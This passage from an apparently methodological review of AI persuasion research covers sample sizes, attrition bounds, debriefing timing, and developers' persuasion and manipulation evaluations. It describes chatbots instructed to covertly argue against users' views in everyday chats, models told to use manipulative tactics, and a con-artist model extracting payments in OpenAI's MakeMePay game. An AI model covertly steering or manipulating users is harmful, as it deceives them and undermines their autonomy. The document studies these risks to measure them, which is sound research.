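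n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d² ≈ 15.7 × s² / d²

Here d is the effect the researchers want to detect, and s is the residual standard deviation, the spread left in people's answers after adjusting for their first answers. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5 per cent significance threshold. The 0.84 gives the study 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of a significant result if the true effect is d.

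With a residual standard deviation of 20, detecting a 10-point effect requires 63 people per group. If 15 per cent of that effect remains at the follow-up, detecting the remaining 1.5 points requires about 2,790 per group. If 65 per cent of participants return, the researchers need to recruit about 4,290 per group.

| Effect left | People who must return, per group | People to recruit, per group |
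| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 points | 63 | 97 |
| 5 points | 250 | 390 |
| 3 points | 700 | 1,070 |
| 1.5 points | 2,790 | 4,290 |

It is easy to guess too low a residual standard deviation for a follow-up survey, because people's first answers predict their answers ten minutes later much better than their answers ten months later. On a slider with a standard deviation of 26, a correlation of 0.9 between the two answers leaves a residual standard deviation of 11, while a correlation of 0.64 leaves 20. A researcher who planned for 0.9 and got 0.64 would have less than a third of the people needed.

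Asking several questions on the issue and averaging the responses makes the first and later answers less noisy, which raises the correlation between them. Background data are a poor substitute for a first answer. Broockman and colleagues cite an experiment in which commercial and administrative data explained 0.5 per cent of the variation in people's presidential vote choice, so adjusting for those data would reduce the required sample by only 0.5 per cent.

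Paying participants more to return for the follow-up can cost less than recruiting more participants. Raising the return rate from 65 to 80 per cent would reduce the number of recruits the study needs per group by 800, to 3,490.

### Why "not significant" doesn't mean "gone"

Suppose the budget allows for only 500 returning participants per group. The standard error is then about 1.3 points, and the study has only a 22 per cent chance of detecting a true effect of 1.5 points. If the estimate is 1.5, its 95 per cent interval runs from −1.0 to 4.0. That isn't statistically significant, but if the initial effect was 10 points, as much as 40 per cent of it could remain.

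Lin and colleagues had this problem in their study of the US presidential election. In their simulations, a comparison of the groups detected the immediate effect about twice as often as the follow-up effect. In the real data, the chatbots' follow-up effects on how likely people were to vote were 42 per cent of their original size among Harris supporters and 36 per cent among Trump supporters, but neither was statistically significant.

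To show that an effect has gone, researchers need to decide beforehand on the smallest effect that would matter, then show that the whole confidence interval lies below it. The same formula gives the sample size. If the smallest effect that would matter is 1 point and the true effect is now zero, a study needs about 6,280 returning participants per group for an 80 per cent chance of ruling out an effect that large.

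A retained share needs its own interval, because both the effects in the ratio are uncertain. If F is the follow-up effect, I is the immediate effect and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then approximately

(SE of share / share)² = (SE of F / F)² + (SE of I / I)² − 2ρ × (SE of F / F) × (SE of I / I)

In the immigration experiment by Chen and colleagues, the retained share was 57 per cent. The standard errors were about 16 per cent of the follow-up effect and 7 per cent of the immediate effect. If the two errors were uncorrelated, the interval would run from 38 to 76 per cent. But many of the same people contributed to both estimates, so the errors are probably correlated. A correlation of 0.5 would narrow the interval to between 42 and 72 per cent.

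Researchers who have the raw data can use a bootstrap instead. The software draws participants at random, with replacement, until it has a new sample of the same size, then recalculates both effects and their ratio. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95 per cent of the ratios is the interval. If the immediate effect is close to zero, the ratio varies widely between samples, and it is better to report only the two effects in points.

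The retained share can also depend on the choice of outcome. In the immigration experiment, it was 57 per cent for the index of three questions, but 45, 37 and 45 per cent for the individual questions scored as yes or no. These differences could be due to chance. But a researcher who chose the outcome after seeing the data could report as little as 37 or as much as 57 per cent, so the preregistration should specify the outcome.

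### Who comes back

Losing a third of the participants at random only makes the estimate less precise. Differential attrition, meaning dropout that differs between conditions, can make an effect appear where none exists, as in the earlier example of opponents who quit in irritation. It can also happen between surveys. Broockman and colleagues give the example of phone calls supporting Hillary Clinton that put Trump supporters off answering later surveys.

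The simplest check is to compare how many people returned in each group and what they were like beforehand. In Chen and colleagues' follow-up, the share who did not return was 34.8 and 34.6 per cent in the two chatbot groups, 36.0 per cent in the video group and 32.1 per cent in the placebo group. The gap between the chatbot and placebo groups could easily be due to chance. In every group, those who returned were about two years older than the original participants, but the returning groups did not differ significantly from each other on any of 14 traits measured at the start.

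Groups that match on 14 traits may still differ on a fifteenth, such as how much people resent being argued with. Lee (2008), in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, developed a way to calculate how much this could bias the results. He was studying a US job-training programme that affected who had a job, and he could observe wages only for people who had one. His method, now called Lee bounds, removes the surplus people from the group with more data, first from one end of the distribution of outcomes and then from the other.

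Here is a small example, with 12 people in each group. Eight return from the persuasion group, with an average of 56. Ten return from the control group, with answers of 30, 35, 40, 45, 50, 50, 55, 60, 65 and 70, which average 50. The simple difference is 6 points. The control group has two surplus people, who would not have come back if they had been in the persuasion group, but nobody knows which two. If they are the two lowest, the other eight average 54.4. If they are the two highest, the others average 45.6. The bounds are therefore

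lower bound = 56 − 54.4 = 1.6

upper bound = 56 − 45.6 = 10.4

Apart from sampling error, the effect on people who would have returned for the follow-up whichever group they were in lies between these figures. Researchers can narrow the bounds by trimming on each person's change since their first answer, which usually varies less between people than the answer itself.

The width of the bounds depends on the difference in return rates between the groups, not on how many people are missing overall. At one point, about 54 per cent of people in Lee's data had missing wages, but the share was nearly equal in both groups, and the bounds on the programme's effect were 4.2 and 4.3 per cent. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a field experiment on how people work with AI, had to trim 29 per cent of its control group for one task. The estimate was +0.77, but the bounds were −1.58 and +1.90,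 so the direction of the effect was uncertain.

In the immigration experiment, the method would trim about 3.8 per cent of the placebo group. If the residual answers are roughly bell-shaped, the chatbot's effect after five weeks would be between about 0.14 and 0.27 points, so differential attrition alone is unlikely to explain the effect.

Lee bounds assume that the treatment affects returning in only one direction (monotonicity). A persuasive chat can discourage some people from taking the next survey or encourage some to take it, but not both. If it drove away 50 people and attracted 50 different ones, the return rates would be equal and the bounds would wrongly show no selection bias. Okamoto (2023), in *Robustify and Tighten the Lee Bounds*, notes that it is sometimes unclear whether this assumption holds and proposes a weaker version. *Generalized Lee Bounds* (2020) describes how trimming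 within groups of similar people can tighten the bounds.

Small differences in dropout between groups matter much more at follow-up than on the day, because the effect is smaller by then. With a residual standard deviation of 20, trimming 2 per cent of one group moves its average by about a point. In the follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues, a point is small next to the immediate effect of 12.9 points, but it is over half of the 1.9 points that remained. Their reported checks concern AI's lead over human persuaders. Return rates were similar in the AI and human persuader groups, and the bounds on AI's lead stayed above zero. During the original sessions, dropout differed between conditions in two of the four experiments, but the bounds on AI's lead stayed above zero there too.

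Even if both groups return at the same rate, researchers have to re-estimate the immediate effect among those who came back, because these people may have moved further initially. Suppose half the participants are interested in the issue and move 14 points, while the other half are bored and move 6. If 90 per cent of the interested people return but only 40 per cent of the bored ones do, the immediate effect is 10 points among everyone and 11.5 among those who return. If everyone keeps half of their change, the follow-up effect is about 5.8 points, and dividing it by 10 instead of 11.5 would overstate the retained share as 58 per cent.

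This correction made little difference for Hackenburg and colleagues, whose re-estimate of 12.9 points is close to the 13.9 in the first two experiments. The re-estimate still describes only the people who returned for the follow-up.

Researchers can try to estimate the result for all the original participants by weighting those who return. If people of a certain age and opinion return half the time, each one who does return counts double. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, where an LLM argued against conspiracy theories about the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. A month later, the people it had argued with scored 3.3 points lower than the control groups on belief in other popular conspiracy theories. There was some evidence that whether people returned depended on their condition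 and on their beliefs after the conversation. With weighting, the difference shrank to 2.3 points and was no longer significant.

### When to ask again

A follow-up after one week tests whether the effect outlasts the session, when the arguments, and perhaps the researchers' wishes, are fresh in participants' minds. It can't show whether the effect will last until an election in six months. If the effect has disappeared after six months, a single survey at that point can't show whether it lasted two days or five months. For example, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) followed up 47 people once, after 14 to 16 days, and acknowledges that this can't show the full course of the change.

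Measuring the effect after two different delays lets researchers begin to distinguish between shapes of decay. The three curves described earlier all start at 9 points and pass through 3 on day 28, but they predict effects of 0, 1.6 and 3.0 points on day 182. With 2,790 returning participants per group, the interval is about one point either way, just narrow enough to separate the three predictions.

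The early survey can be much smaller because more of the effect remains. Detecting 4.5 points takes about 310 people per group. If 80 per cent return after a week, the researchers can invite 400 randomly chosen people per group to the early survey and send everyone else only the late one.

Choosing at random who takes the early survey also lets researchers test whether it affects the late one. A survey after a week may remind people of the conversation, or prompt them to repeat their answer months later. Subtracting the control group's average doesn't remove this effect, because that group had no persuasive conversation to remember. If the persuasive effect after six months is the same whether or not people took the early survey, the early survey probably did little harm. With only 400 people per group in the early survey, though, this comparison has a margin of error of about 3.6 points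 either way. Researchers who are seriously worried about repeated surveying would need a much larger early group.

News between the surveys can also shrink the measured effect, even if participants forget nothing, for example by exposing the control group to some of the chatbot's arguments. Chen and colleagues ran their immigration experiment just before Christmas 2024 and their follow-up from 22 to 27 January 2025. President Trump had taken office on 20 January and signed several immigration orders that day.

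Researchers can reduce the influence of any single event by recruiting over several weeks and surveying each person after the same delay, so that "day 30" falls on many different dates. Hackenburg and colleagues instead followed up with everyone in the same month, so the delay differed between experiments. Their five-month and ten-month results therefore also differ in the models used and the news in between.

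The follow-up also has to ask about the same opinion. After their two experiments, Costello and colleagues asked about new events, including a second apparent attempt on Trump's life and a shooting at a church in Michigan. This is a good test of whether scepticism spreads to other theories, and the results were mixed. It doesn't measure how long people's views of the original theory lasted.

### What to tell participants, and when

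Researchers normally debrief participants at the end of a study, explaining what it was about and correcting anything misleading. In a persuasion study, the debriefing can undo part of the effect. If a conversation would have left opinions shifted by 3 points after a month, and learning that the AI was instructed to persuade removes 2 of them, the follow-up survey will measure 1 point, the lasting effect of persuasion and debriefing combined. A campaign that never tells voters about those instructions would have the full 3-point effect.

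If little of the persuasive effect remains at follow-up, readers can't interpret that result without knowing what participants learned after the first session. Costello and colleagues mention "a short debrief" at the end of each experiment but don't describe its contents.

Delaying the debriefing until after the last survey solves the measurement problem but leaves people misled for longer. In the US election experiment by Lin and colleagues, participants read that the AI was neutral and non-judgemental, although it had instructions to support one candidate. Until participants know about those instructions, they can hardly decide freely whether to let their data be used, or how far to trust what they heard.

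False claims make the conflict worse. Someone who has heard an invented fact about a vaccine may act on it before the follow-up, or repeat it to people who never agreed to take part in the study. Participants also can't be relied on to notice false claims. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

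How long a debriefing can wait depends on what the chatbot said. If participants knew from the start that an AI would argue for one side, and its claims were accurate, little is left to reveal and a delay does little harm. If it made factual errors, the researchers can correct those at once and explain the study's purpose later. The follow-up then measures how long the opinion lasts after a correction, which is useful but doesn't show how long it would have lasted without one. False claims about health or voting procedures should be corrected before anyone leaves the session, even though the researchers then can't measure what would have happened without the correction. They could instead study false beliefs about an invented company or a fictional town, which can't hurt anyone, but people may forget those faster than claims about subjects they care about.

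If the material is harmless, a study can measure the debriefing's effect by randomising its timing. Half of each group is debriefed immediately, and the other half is debriefed after a follow-up survey one week later. The difference between the persuasive effects in the two halves at follow-up shows how much the debriefing removed. An ethics board might accept a one-week delay even if it would refuse a six-month one.

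A delayed debriefing must also reach people who don't come back. If the researchers put it at the end of the late survey, and 35 per cent of a 4,290-person persuasion group never opens that survey, about 1,500 people won't see it. The researchers need to send everyone a separate message, on a set date that doesn't depend on the follow-up.

### Several conversations

People who use a chatbot every day may hear the same case many times, so a follow-up after one conversation may understate the effect of regular exposure. If someone talks with a persuasive AI once a month, their views might move a little closer to the AI's position each time, or they might shift by the same amount after each conversation and then revert.

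*Talk2AI* (2026) provides data on repeated conversations from 770 people, chosen to represent Italian adults, who completed four waves of the study. Researchers can use such data to track how opinions and trust change from one wave to the next. To find out how much of that change comes from repeating the persuasion, they also need to randomly assign some people to fewer persuasive conversations.

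The basic design has two sessions a month apart and four groups. One group has a persuasive chat both times, one only the first time, one only the second time, and one never. Whenever people don't get a persuasive chat, they have a neutral one, so that everybody attends the same number of sessions and answers the same surveys. The final survey comes a month after the second session. These results are invented:

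| First session | Second session | Effect in the final survey |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Persuasive | Neutral | 2 points |
| Neutral | Persuasive | 4 points |
| Persuasive | Persuasive | 6 points if the effects add up, 4 if the second chat only restores the first |

An effect above 6 points would mean that the first chat made the second more persuasive or made the second's effect fade more slowly. Without the group that had a persuasive chat only in the second session, the researchers couldn't tell whether two persuasive chats had a larger effect than the first alone because their effects added up or because the second was more recent.

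The test of whether the effects add up compares all four groups:

interaction = both − first only − second only + neither

This calculation combines the errors of four averages instead of two, so detecting a difference of the same size takes twice as many people per group. To distinguish 6 points from 4 with a residual standard deviation of 20, about 3,140 people must return in each group, or 12,560 in all. Researchers who can't afford that many could shorten the gap between sessions so that more of the first effect remains for the second to add to, but the result would then apply to weekly or daily conversations.

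The second chat could repeat the first one's arguments or make new ones. If new arguments add to the effect and repeated ones don't, the gain comes from the extra information. If the chatbot chooses which to use, researchers can't separate the effect of new information from the effect of repetition, so they should also randomise this, or at least keep it the same for everyone.

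## Assigned conversations compared with ordinary chatbot use

Nearly every conversation described so far took place because researchers paid someone to have it. People who use a chatbot at home to plan a holiday or fix a spreadsheet haven't agreed to a ten-minute argument about the minimum wage, and they can close the window if one starts. So an effect of nine points, measured against a good placebo and still present months later, could have almost no influence on public opinion if hardly anyone has such a conversation outside a study.

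### Exposure and acceptance

The distinction that Chen and colleagues take from John Zaller, between receiving a message (exposure) and accepting it, can be written as a product:

average effect on a population = share exposed × average effect on the people exposed

Multiplying the effect of an assigned conversation by a realistic exposure rate gives a rough estimate of influence, if people who encounter the message outside the study react as the participants did.

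People who choose to talk to a political chatbot may be persuaded less than people assigned to do so. In the *Science* study, Hackenburg and colleagues found an average effect of 9.4 points, but 15.2 among people who initially disagreed. If those people were half the sample, the rest moved by only 3.6 points. A campaign that invites voters to discuss rail nationalisation with its chatbot will probably attract people who already favour it. If 2 per cent of those invited accept and each moves by 3.6 points, average opinion among everyone invited shifts by 0.07 points, instead of the 0.19 implied by the 9.4-point average.

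### What it costs to persuade a voter

Chen and colleagues combined exposure and acceptance into a cost per persuaded voter. They started from the effect in their immigration experiment, where the chatbot and the teacher video each still raised support for the tuition policy by about 5 percentage points after five weeks. They then bought advertisements on Meta's platforms to measure the cost of getting someone to talk to a chatbot.

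| Method | Cost per view or conversation | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 percentage points | $100 |
| Chat, after an advertisement on Meta | $3.68 | 5 percentage points | $74 |
| Chat, after an advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 percentage points | $53 |
| Chat with a paid Prolific participant | $2.39 | 5 percentage points | $48 |

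The last column is the cost divided by the effect, so the YouTube figure is $0.05 / 0.0005 = $100.

The advertisement's effect is so small because Chen and colleagues assumed that only 1 per cent of it would remain outside a survey, where nobody tells viewers to pay attention. They had asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners for estimates, which ranged from 1 to 60 per cent with a median of 14, and used the lowest. They did not reduce the chatbot's effect in this way.

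Which method looks cheaper depends on that choice. With the median answer, persuading a voter by advertisement costs about $7, a small fraction of the lowest chatbot figure. If only 1 per cent of the advertisement's effect survives, chatbots are cheaper, but only if real conversations are at least about half to three quarters as effective as those in the experiment. Real conversations seem likely to be less effective, since Chen and colleagues' transcripts suggest that people on Prolific were more persuadable or more willing to engage than those who came through Meta. Chen and colleagues also counted any chat in which the user made at least one statement, and users made only one in 29 of the 102 chats from the $1 offer.

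However, in their 2026 experiments with better models, Chen and colleagues found an immediate effect of 20 percentage points on the same policy, up from 13. If the same share of that effect lasted, the chatbot costs would fall to between $31 and $48.

Reaching enough people is a separate problem. The advertisement offering $1 appeared to 8,253 people and produced 73 chats of at least two statements (0.9 per cent). Chen and colleagues calculate that showing it to 130 million American adults would yield about 57,000 votes, and they think even this may be too high, because people respond more readily to a university than to a campaign. The estimate also treats support for a tuition policy as votes, which is generous because many people who change their minds about tuition won't change their vote.

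### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Someone who controls a chatbot that people already use could tell it to slip arguments into ordinary conversations, without having to recruit anyone. Until recently, researchers had only measured the effect of a chatbot arguing openly in an assigned conversation.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports a preregistered field experiment that directly compares assigned conversations with ordinary chatbot use. The experiment randomly assigned 3,160 participants to one of three groups. The first used a custom chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic arose naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third did the same and then had one overtly persuasive conversation.

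Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single overt conversation moved them by 0.36. Kalla puts these effects at 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes/no question about the policy. On a slider with a standard deviation of 26, they would be 0.9 and 9.4 points.

The overt result is in line with the survey experiments, which makes the covert one more informative. Without the overt group, the covert chatbot's failure could have been explained by an unusually stubborn sample or a policy on which nobody changes their mind. Volunteers being easy to persuade cannot explain the gap between the two results either, because participants were randomly assigned to the two groups from the same pool of volunteers.

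The covert effect may well be zero. If the three groups were equal in size and people's first answers correlated with their final ones at 0.64, its 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.10 standard deviations. Even the top of that range is less than a third of the overt effect.

### From the experiment to the risk

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk that AI persuasion poses to democracies. The argument starts from the correct premise that most existing evidence comes from assigned, overtly persuasive conversations. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) make the same complaint about "enforced exposure" in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*.

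The next premise, that chatbots cannot force users into an overtly persuasive conversation, is also true. But people can choose to have one, and a campaign can invite them to. The conclusion therefore also depends on few people doing so, which the experiment didn't test.

The experiment found that covert persuasion by a chatbot was weak for one economic policy over eight weeks. Generalizing from this result assumes that other chatbots would be about as weak on other issues. Immigration or vaccines might come up more often in conversation, and a better model might find more chances to persuade or use them better.

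The survey experiments measured how much people's views change when they have the conversation, and views in Kalla's overt group changed about as much. The experiments' results overstate the risk only if someone applies them to the whole electorate, as if every voter would have the conversation.

### Testing explanations for the tenfold gap

The covert chatbot may have delivered few arguments because people rarely mentioned the policy. If the 0.034 is an average over everyone assigned to that chatbot, as in a standard analysis, it includes people who never raised the topic and so received no arguments about it. If only one user in ten raised it, the covert arguments would have moved those users by 0.34 standard deviations, almost exactly as much as the overt conversation did, and exposure would explain the gap. If everyone raised it, the covert arguments were about a tenth as effective as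 the overt ones.

Giving everyone somewhat fewer arguments would not be enough. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited their AI's message length and speed, it made two thirds fewer checkable claims but still moved opinions by almost 10 points. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conversations that reduce belief in conspiracy theories, telling the AI to be as brief as possible roughly halved the length of its replies without detectably weakening the effect.

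The covert arguments may also have been too subtle, because a chatbot that has to pass for a neutral assistant can't press its case for nine minutes. *Just the Facts* suggests that it doesn't have to. When the researchers removed the AI's instruction to persuade but still let it give relevant facts and counterarguments, conspiracy belief fell by 11.6 points, statistically indistinguishable from the drop with the standard version. The effect weakened only when they told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument. So a covert chatbot should still persuade if it gives relevant facts, but may not if it leaves them out to avoid suspicion. Conspiracy beliefs may be unusual, though, since they depend heavily on factual claims that an AI can rebut.

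Another hint comes from shopping, where Werner and colleagues' AI assistant steered even people who didn't notice it doing so. But the participants had come to the assistant to choose a product, so they were certain to be exposed to its steering. They probably also cared less about the product than most people care about economic policy.

Fading could account for some of the gap between the overt and covert effects. The covert arguments were spread over eight weeks, while the overt conversation came at the end. If the final survey followed straight after that conversation, it measured the overt effect while it was fresh and the covert effect after up to two months of fading. If effects fade along the curve that fits the one-month results in the *Science* study, a conversation on a random day of the eight weeks would retain, on average, 41 to 47 per cent of its effect by the end. That reduces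 the overt effect from 0.36 to between 0.15 and 0.17 standard deviations, which is still four or five times the covert effect.

Fading and low exposure together could explain the whole gap. The average effect would be 0.034 if 20 to 23 per cent of users raised the policy once, on a random day, and the covert arguments worked as well as the overt ones, with effects that faded at the usual rate.

Demand effects could have inflated only the overt result, because people who don't notice an argument can't try to please anyone by agreeing with it. Based on the evidence discussed earlier, demand could account for two or three points of a nine-point effect. Subtracting three points, or 0.12 standard deviations, leaves an overt effect of 0.24 standard deviations, still seven times the covert one. *Just the Facts* also provides no evidence that making the purpose obvious increases the effect. When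 the researchers told participants that the AI would try to persuade them, belief fell by 9.1 points, slightly less than in the standard version, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

Low exposure combined with fading therefore looks like the best explanation, though subtlety may also contribute. To test this, researchers could add a group that uses the unmodified chatbot for eight weeks, then ask its members to discuss the policy with the covert chatbot on the same day as the overt group's conversation and for the same length of time. A shift in opinion of about 0.36 standard deviations would mean the original gap came from exposure and fading, while a shift of about 0.03 would mean it came from subtlety or demand. Following up the overt group a month later would show how much of the gap comes from fading, and a disguised final survey would help separate demand from subtlety.

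Some members of the existing unmodified group will also have raised the policy. They are a natural placebo group for the people who raised it with the covert chatbot, much like people who open the door to a canvasser with an unrelated appeal. By comparing the two groups, we could estimate acceptance among those who were exposed. The comparison should include everyone from the first time they raise the policy, because the covert chatbot's reply could affect whether they raise it again.

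### When people ask, and when campaigns invite them

People seek out political information from chatbots, so exposure doesn't depend entirely on a topic happening to come up. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) calls chatbots an increasingly important source of political information. For CITP's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 American ChatGPT users put the same questions, including whom to vote for, to their own accounts in the last days before the November midterms. Each user asked twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off, and two AI judges rated the answers for partisan slant. This is a good way to check what ChatGPT tells different users, but it can't show how often people ask such questions, because the researchers chose the questions.

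Campaigns are also trying to influence chatbots' answers without controlling the chatbots. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) quotes Jordan Haines, chief technology officer of the liberal-leaning group Run for Something, who believes candidates have "an immense amount of control" over what chatbots say about them. Haines has a reason to believe this, since he leads a team that built a system for this work. If he is right, a voter who asks about a candidate could get the campaign's case from a chatbot that nobody has told to persuade. Kalla's covert group doesn't represent that situation, because those users weren't necessarily looking for advice on the policy.

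Few voters have responded to direct invitations. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes campaigns using AI text messages to hear from more voters and sometimes to persuade them. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, reports that one campaign got replies from 1.7 per cent of the voters it targeted, and that only 10 to 20 per cent of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more.

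A small effect on many people can add up to more than a large effect on a few. If 1.7 per cent of voters reply to a message and replying has a 21-point effect, as in Kalla's overt group, support rises by 0.36 percentage points across everyone contacted. If half the electorate used a chatbot with the covert instruction and the true effect is 1 point, support would rise by 0.5 points across the electorate. Both chatbots in the experiment argued against people's existing views, so a campaign pushing everyone in the same direction would probably gain less.

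It also covers only eight weeks. If every eight weeks added 0.034 standard deviations and none of the effect faded, the total after a year would be 0.22 standard deviations. Changes in opinion do fade, so the real total would be lower, and an experiment would have to run much longer to find where it levels off.

Outreach by AI could also make people think less of a campaign. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch studied how people in the United States and Britain judge such outreach, and they report that people viewed outreach less favorably when it tried to persuade and when it used AI. Studies that measure only opinion change among people who have to take part would miss that.

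### Why no large effect has appeared in elections

Karthik Tadepalli argues that if AI were a superhuman persuader outside studies, the effects should be visible by now. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 midterms. Republicans accounted for about 90 per cent of that, yet polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points. Tadepalli also cites the covert foreign operations that OpenAI has been exposing since 2024. None of the five in the company's first report drew much engagement from real audiences, and many replied to their own posts because nobody else did. He calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion", because participants volunteer their attention and treat the AI as a trusted source.

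Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, similarly argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026) that getting someone's attention is hard and changing a view they already hold is harder still. The experiments support the first claim better than the second, because people who start out opposed move further than average in an assigned conversation, at least for a while.

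Both essays appeared before Kalla's experiment, which gives better evidence than election results can. An advertisement made with AI is still an advertisement, so we can learn little about conversations from its failure. Foreign accounts that nobody reads can't show whether readers would have been persuaded. A four-point polling error has many possible causes and could easily hide an effect of a few tenths of a point. The lack of a visible effect on election results is good evidence against a swing of several points caused by AI, but not against a smaller shift that could decide a close race.

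Campaigns that text voters could measure a chatbot's lasting effect by randomising the topic it discusses. If 1.7 per cent of voters replied and the lasting effect on them were 5 percentage points, the average effect across everyone contacted would be 0.085 points. Detecting that by comparing all the voters who were texted with all those who weren't would take more than five million survey responses per group. If everyone got the same invitation and the chatbot discussed an unrelated subject with half of those who replied, the campaign would need about 1,570 people who replied in each group, which would mean texting roughly 92,000 voters per group.

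## How developers and public bodies test persuasion

Before releasing a model, AI developers run tests to decide whether it needs extra safeguards. Several have tested persuasion, usually with simpler methods than academic researchers use. Release tests only have to show whether the model has crossed a threshold at which the developer would restrict it or hold it back, so they don't have to measure an effect precisely.

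### OpenAI's ratings and games

OpenAI used to treat persuasion as a potentially severe risk. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* listed persuasion as one of four tracked categories, alongside cybersecurity, models acting autonomously, and biological, nuclear and similar weapons.

OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card*, the safety report published with that model in January 2025, describes the company's tests from that period. One test used posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change it. OpenAI had its models reply to old posts, then asked human evaluators to rate the persuasiveness of those replies and of persuasive human ones from 1 to 5. Across 3,000 ratings, a reply by GPT-4o, o1 or o3-mini had roughly an 80 to 90 per cent chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen human reply.

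The evaluators judged whether a reply was persuasive, but nobody measured whether it changed their opinions. O'Keefe's review found that such ratings are a poor guide to attitude change. The percentile also doesn't measure how far apart the AI and human scores are. The AI would be at the 100th percentile if every AI reply scored 4 and every human reply scored 3, and it would also be there if the scores were 5 and 1.

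In another test, people saw two short political messages written by different models and picked the more persuasive one. This test has the same weakness, since the better of two messages may still persuade nobody.

OpenAI also had models play games against each other. In MakeMePay, one model plays a con artist and another, always GPT-4o, plays someone who has just received $100 and should spend it rationally. Before OpenAI added safety measures, o3-mini got a payment in 79 per cent of 1,000 conversations. It took only 9 per cent of the available money, or about $11 from each victim who paid. In MakeMeSay, one model tries to get another to say a secret codeword without giving the word away.

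MakeMePay has no control conversation. If GPT-4o also paid in 70 per cent of conversations with a model that simply asked for money, manipulation would account for only 9 of the 79 percentage points.

OpenAI rated o3-mini "Medium" for persuasion, below its "High" threshold, and removed the category three months later. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) limits the framework to risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI moved persuasion to other policies, including investigations of misuse and limits on using its tools for political campaigning. It didn't say in the announcement which criterion persuasion failed. Shyam Krishna of the research organisation RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that the company might now see persuasion as a broader matter for society and regulators.

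OpenAI has since returned to manipulation in a different document. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, designed to meet European and Californian rules, lists harmful manipulation as a key risk category. The Preparedness Framework still leaves manipulation out. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives the models' levels under the Preparedness Framework for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risk, and AI self-improvement.

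### Google DeepMind's human trials

Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion. The current version, in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), covers a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, where this could reasonably result in additional severe harm. The company calls the threshold exploratory and does not quantify "substantially", but it specifies that "additional" means compared with a world without generative AI.

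Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, describe the trials behind Google's assessment of Gemini 3 Pro. They ran nine studies on public policy, investments and food supplements, with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants gave an opinion or preference on a 0–100 scale. Two thirds of them, in two groups, then had at least five exchanges with a model with a covert goal, such as turning them against a policy. The researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics with one group but not the other. The remaining third turned over information cards, which also favoured one side.

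The cards are therefore a comparison condition, not a placebo. They suit a threshold that compares AI with a world without it, but they hide how far the AI moved people in total. Akbulut and colleagues report odds ratios, which makes this harder to see. Suppose 40 per cent of people switch sides after talking with the AI, 25 per cent after reading the cards and 10 per cent after no task. Then

odds ratio against the cards = (0.40 / 0.60) / (0.25 / 0.75) = 2

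odds ratio against no task = (0.40 / 0.60) / (0.10 / 0.90) = 6

If better-written cards persuaded 35 per cent, the first ratio would fall to 1.2, even though the AI would be as persuasive as before.

The AI had its weakest results in the health studies, where the model without manipulative instructions was less likely than the cards to strengthen people's existing preferences. Akbulut and colleagues raise a possible explanation, which is that the AI may have looked weak because the health cards, which resembled reviews from focus groups, were unusually persuasive. The company's own summary, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), reports that the AI was least effective on health but doesn't mention the cards. A group that had a neutral chat would have shown whether the AI was weak or the cards were strong.

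The researchers took some precautions that should reduce demand effects, though none of them measures those effects directly. People in the investment and health studies thought they were trying out a new platform, so the purpose was less obvious than in an open debate. Participants could also give up part of a bonus to act on their final opinion. In the investment studies, more people staked money after talking with the AI than after reading the cards. In the policy studies, the AI made people more willing to sign a petition, but the differences in donations weren't significant. The petition was anonymous, so signing it was an easy way to please the researchers.

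### Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute

The 2024 study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, still seems to be the company's main public reference on the subject, even though its control condition, which used indisputable facts, was weak. In March 2026, Akbulut and colleagues listed developers' public documents on manipulation, and the study was the document they cited for Anthropic.

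The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, has published much stronger evidence. This includes the *Science* study by Hackenburg and colleagues, which had a placebo chat and a one-month follow-up. The study also shows why a release test can underestimate how persuasive a model could become. Further training for persuasion made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and prompting made them up to 27 per cent more persuasive. A model that moves people 9 points in a standard test might therefore move them 13 or 14 after someone retrains it to persuade.

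| Test | Outcome | Control or comparison | Check for demand | Follow-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, ChangeMyView | Ratings | Human-written replies | None reported | None reported |
| OpenAI, paired messages | Preferences | Another model's message | None reported | None reported |
| OpenAI, model-to-model games | Payments or codewords | Other persuader models | No human participants | No human participants |
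| Anthropic, 2024 | Stated attitudes | Indisputable facts | None reported | None reported |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Beliefs, petitions and money | One-sided cards | Cover stories and money, but no direct test | None reported |
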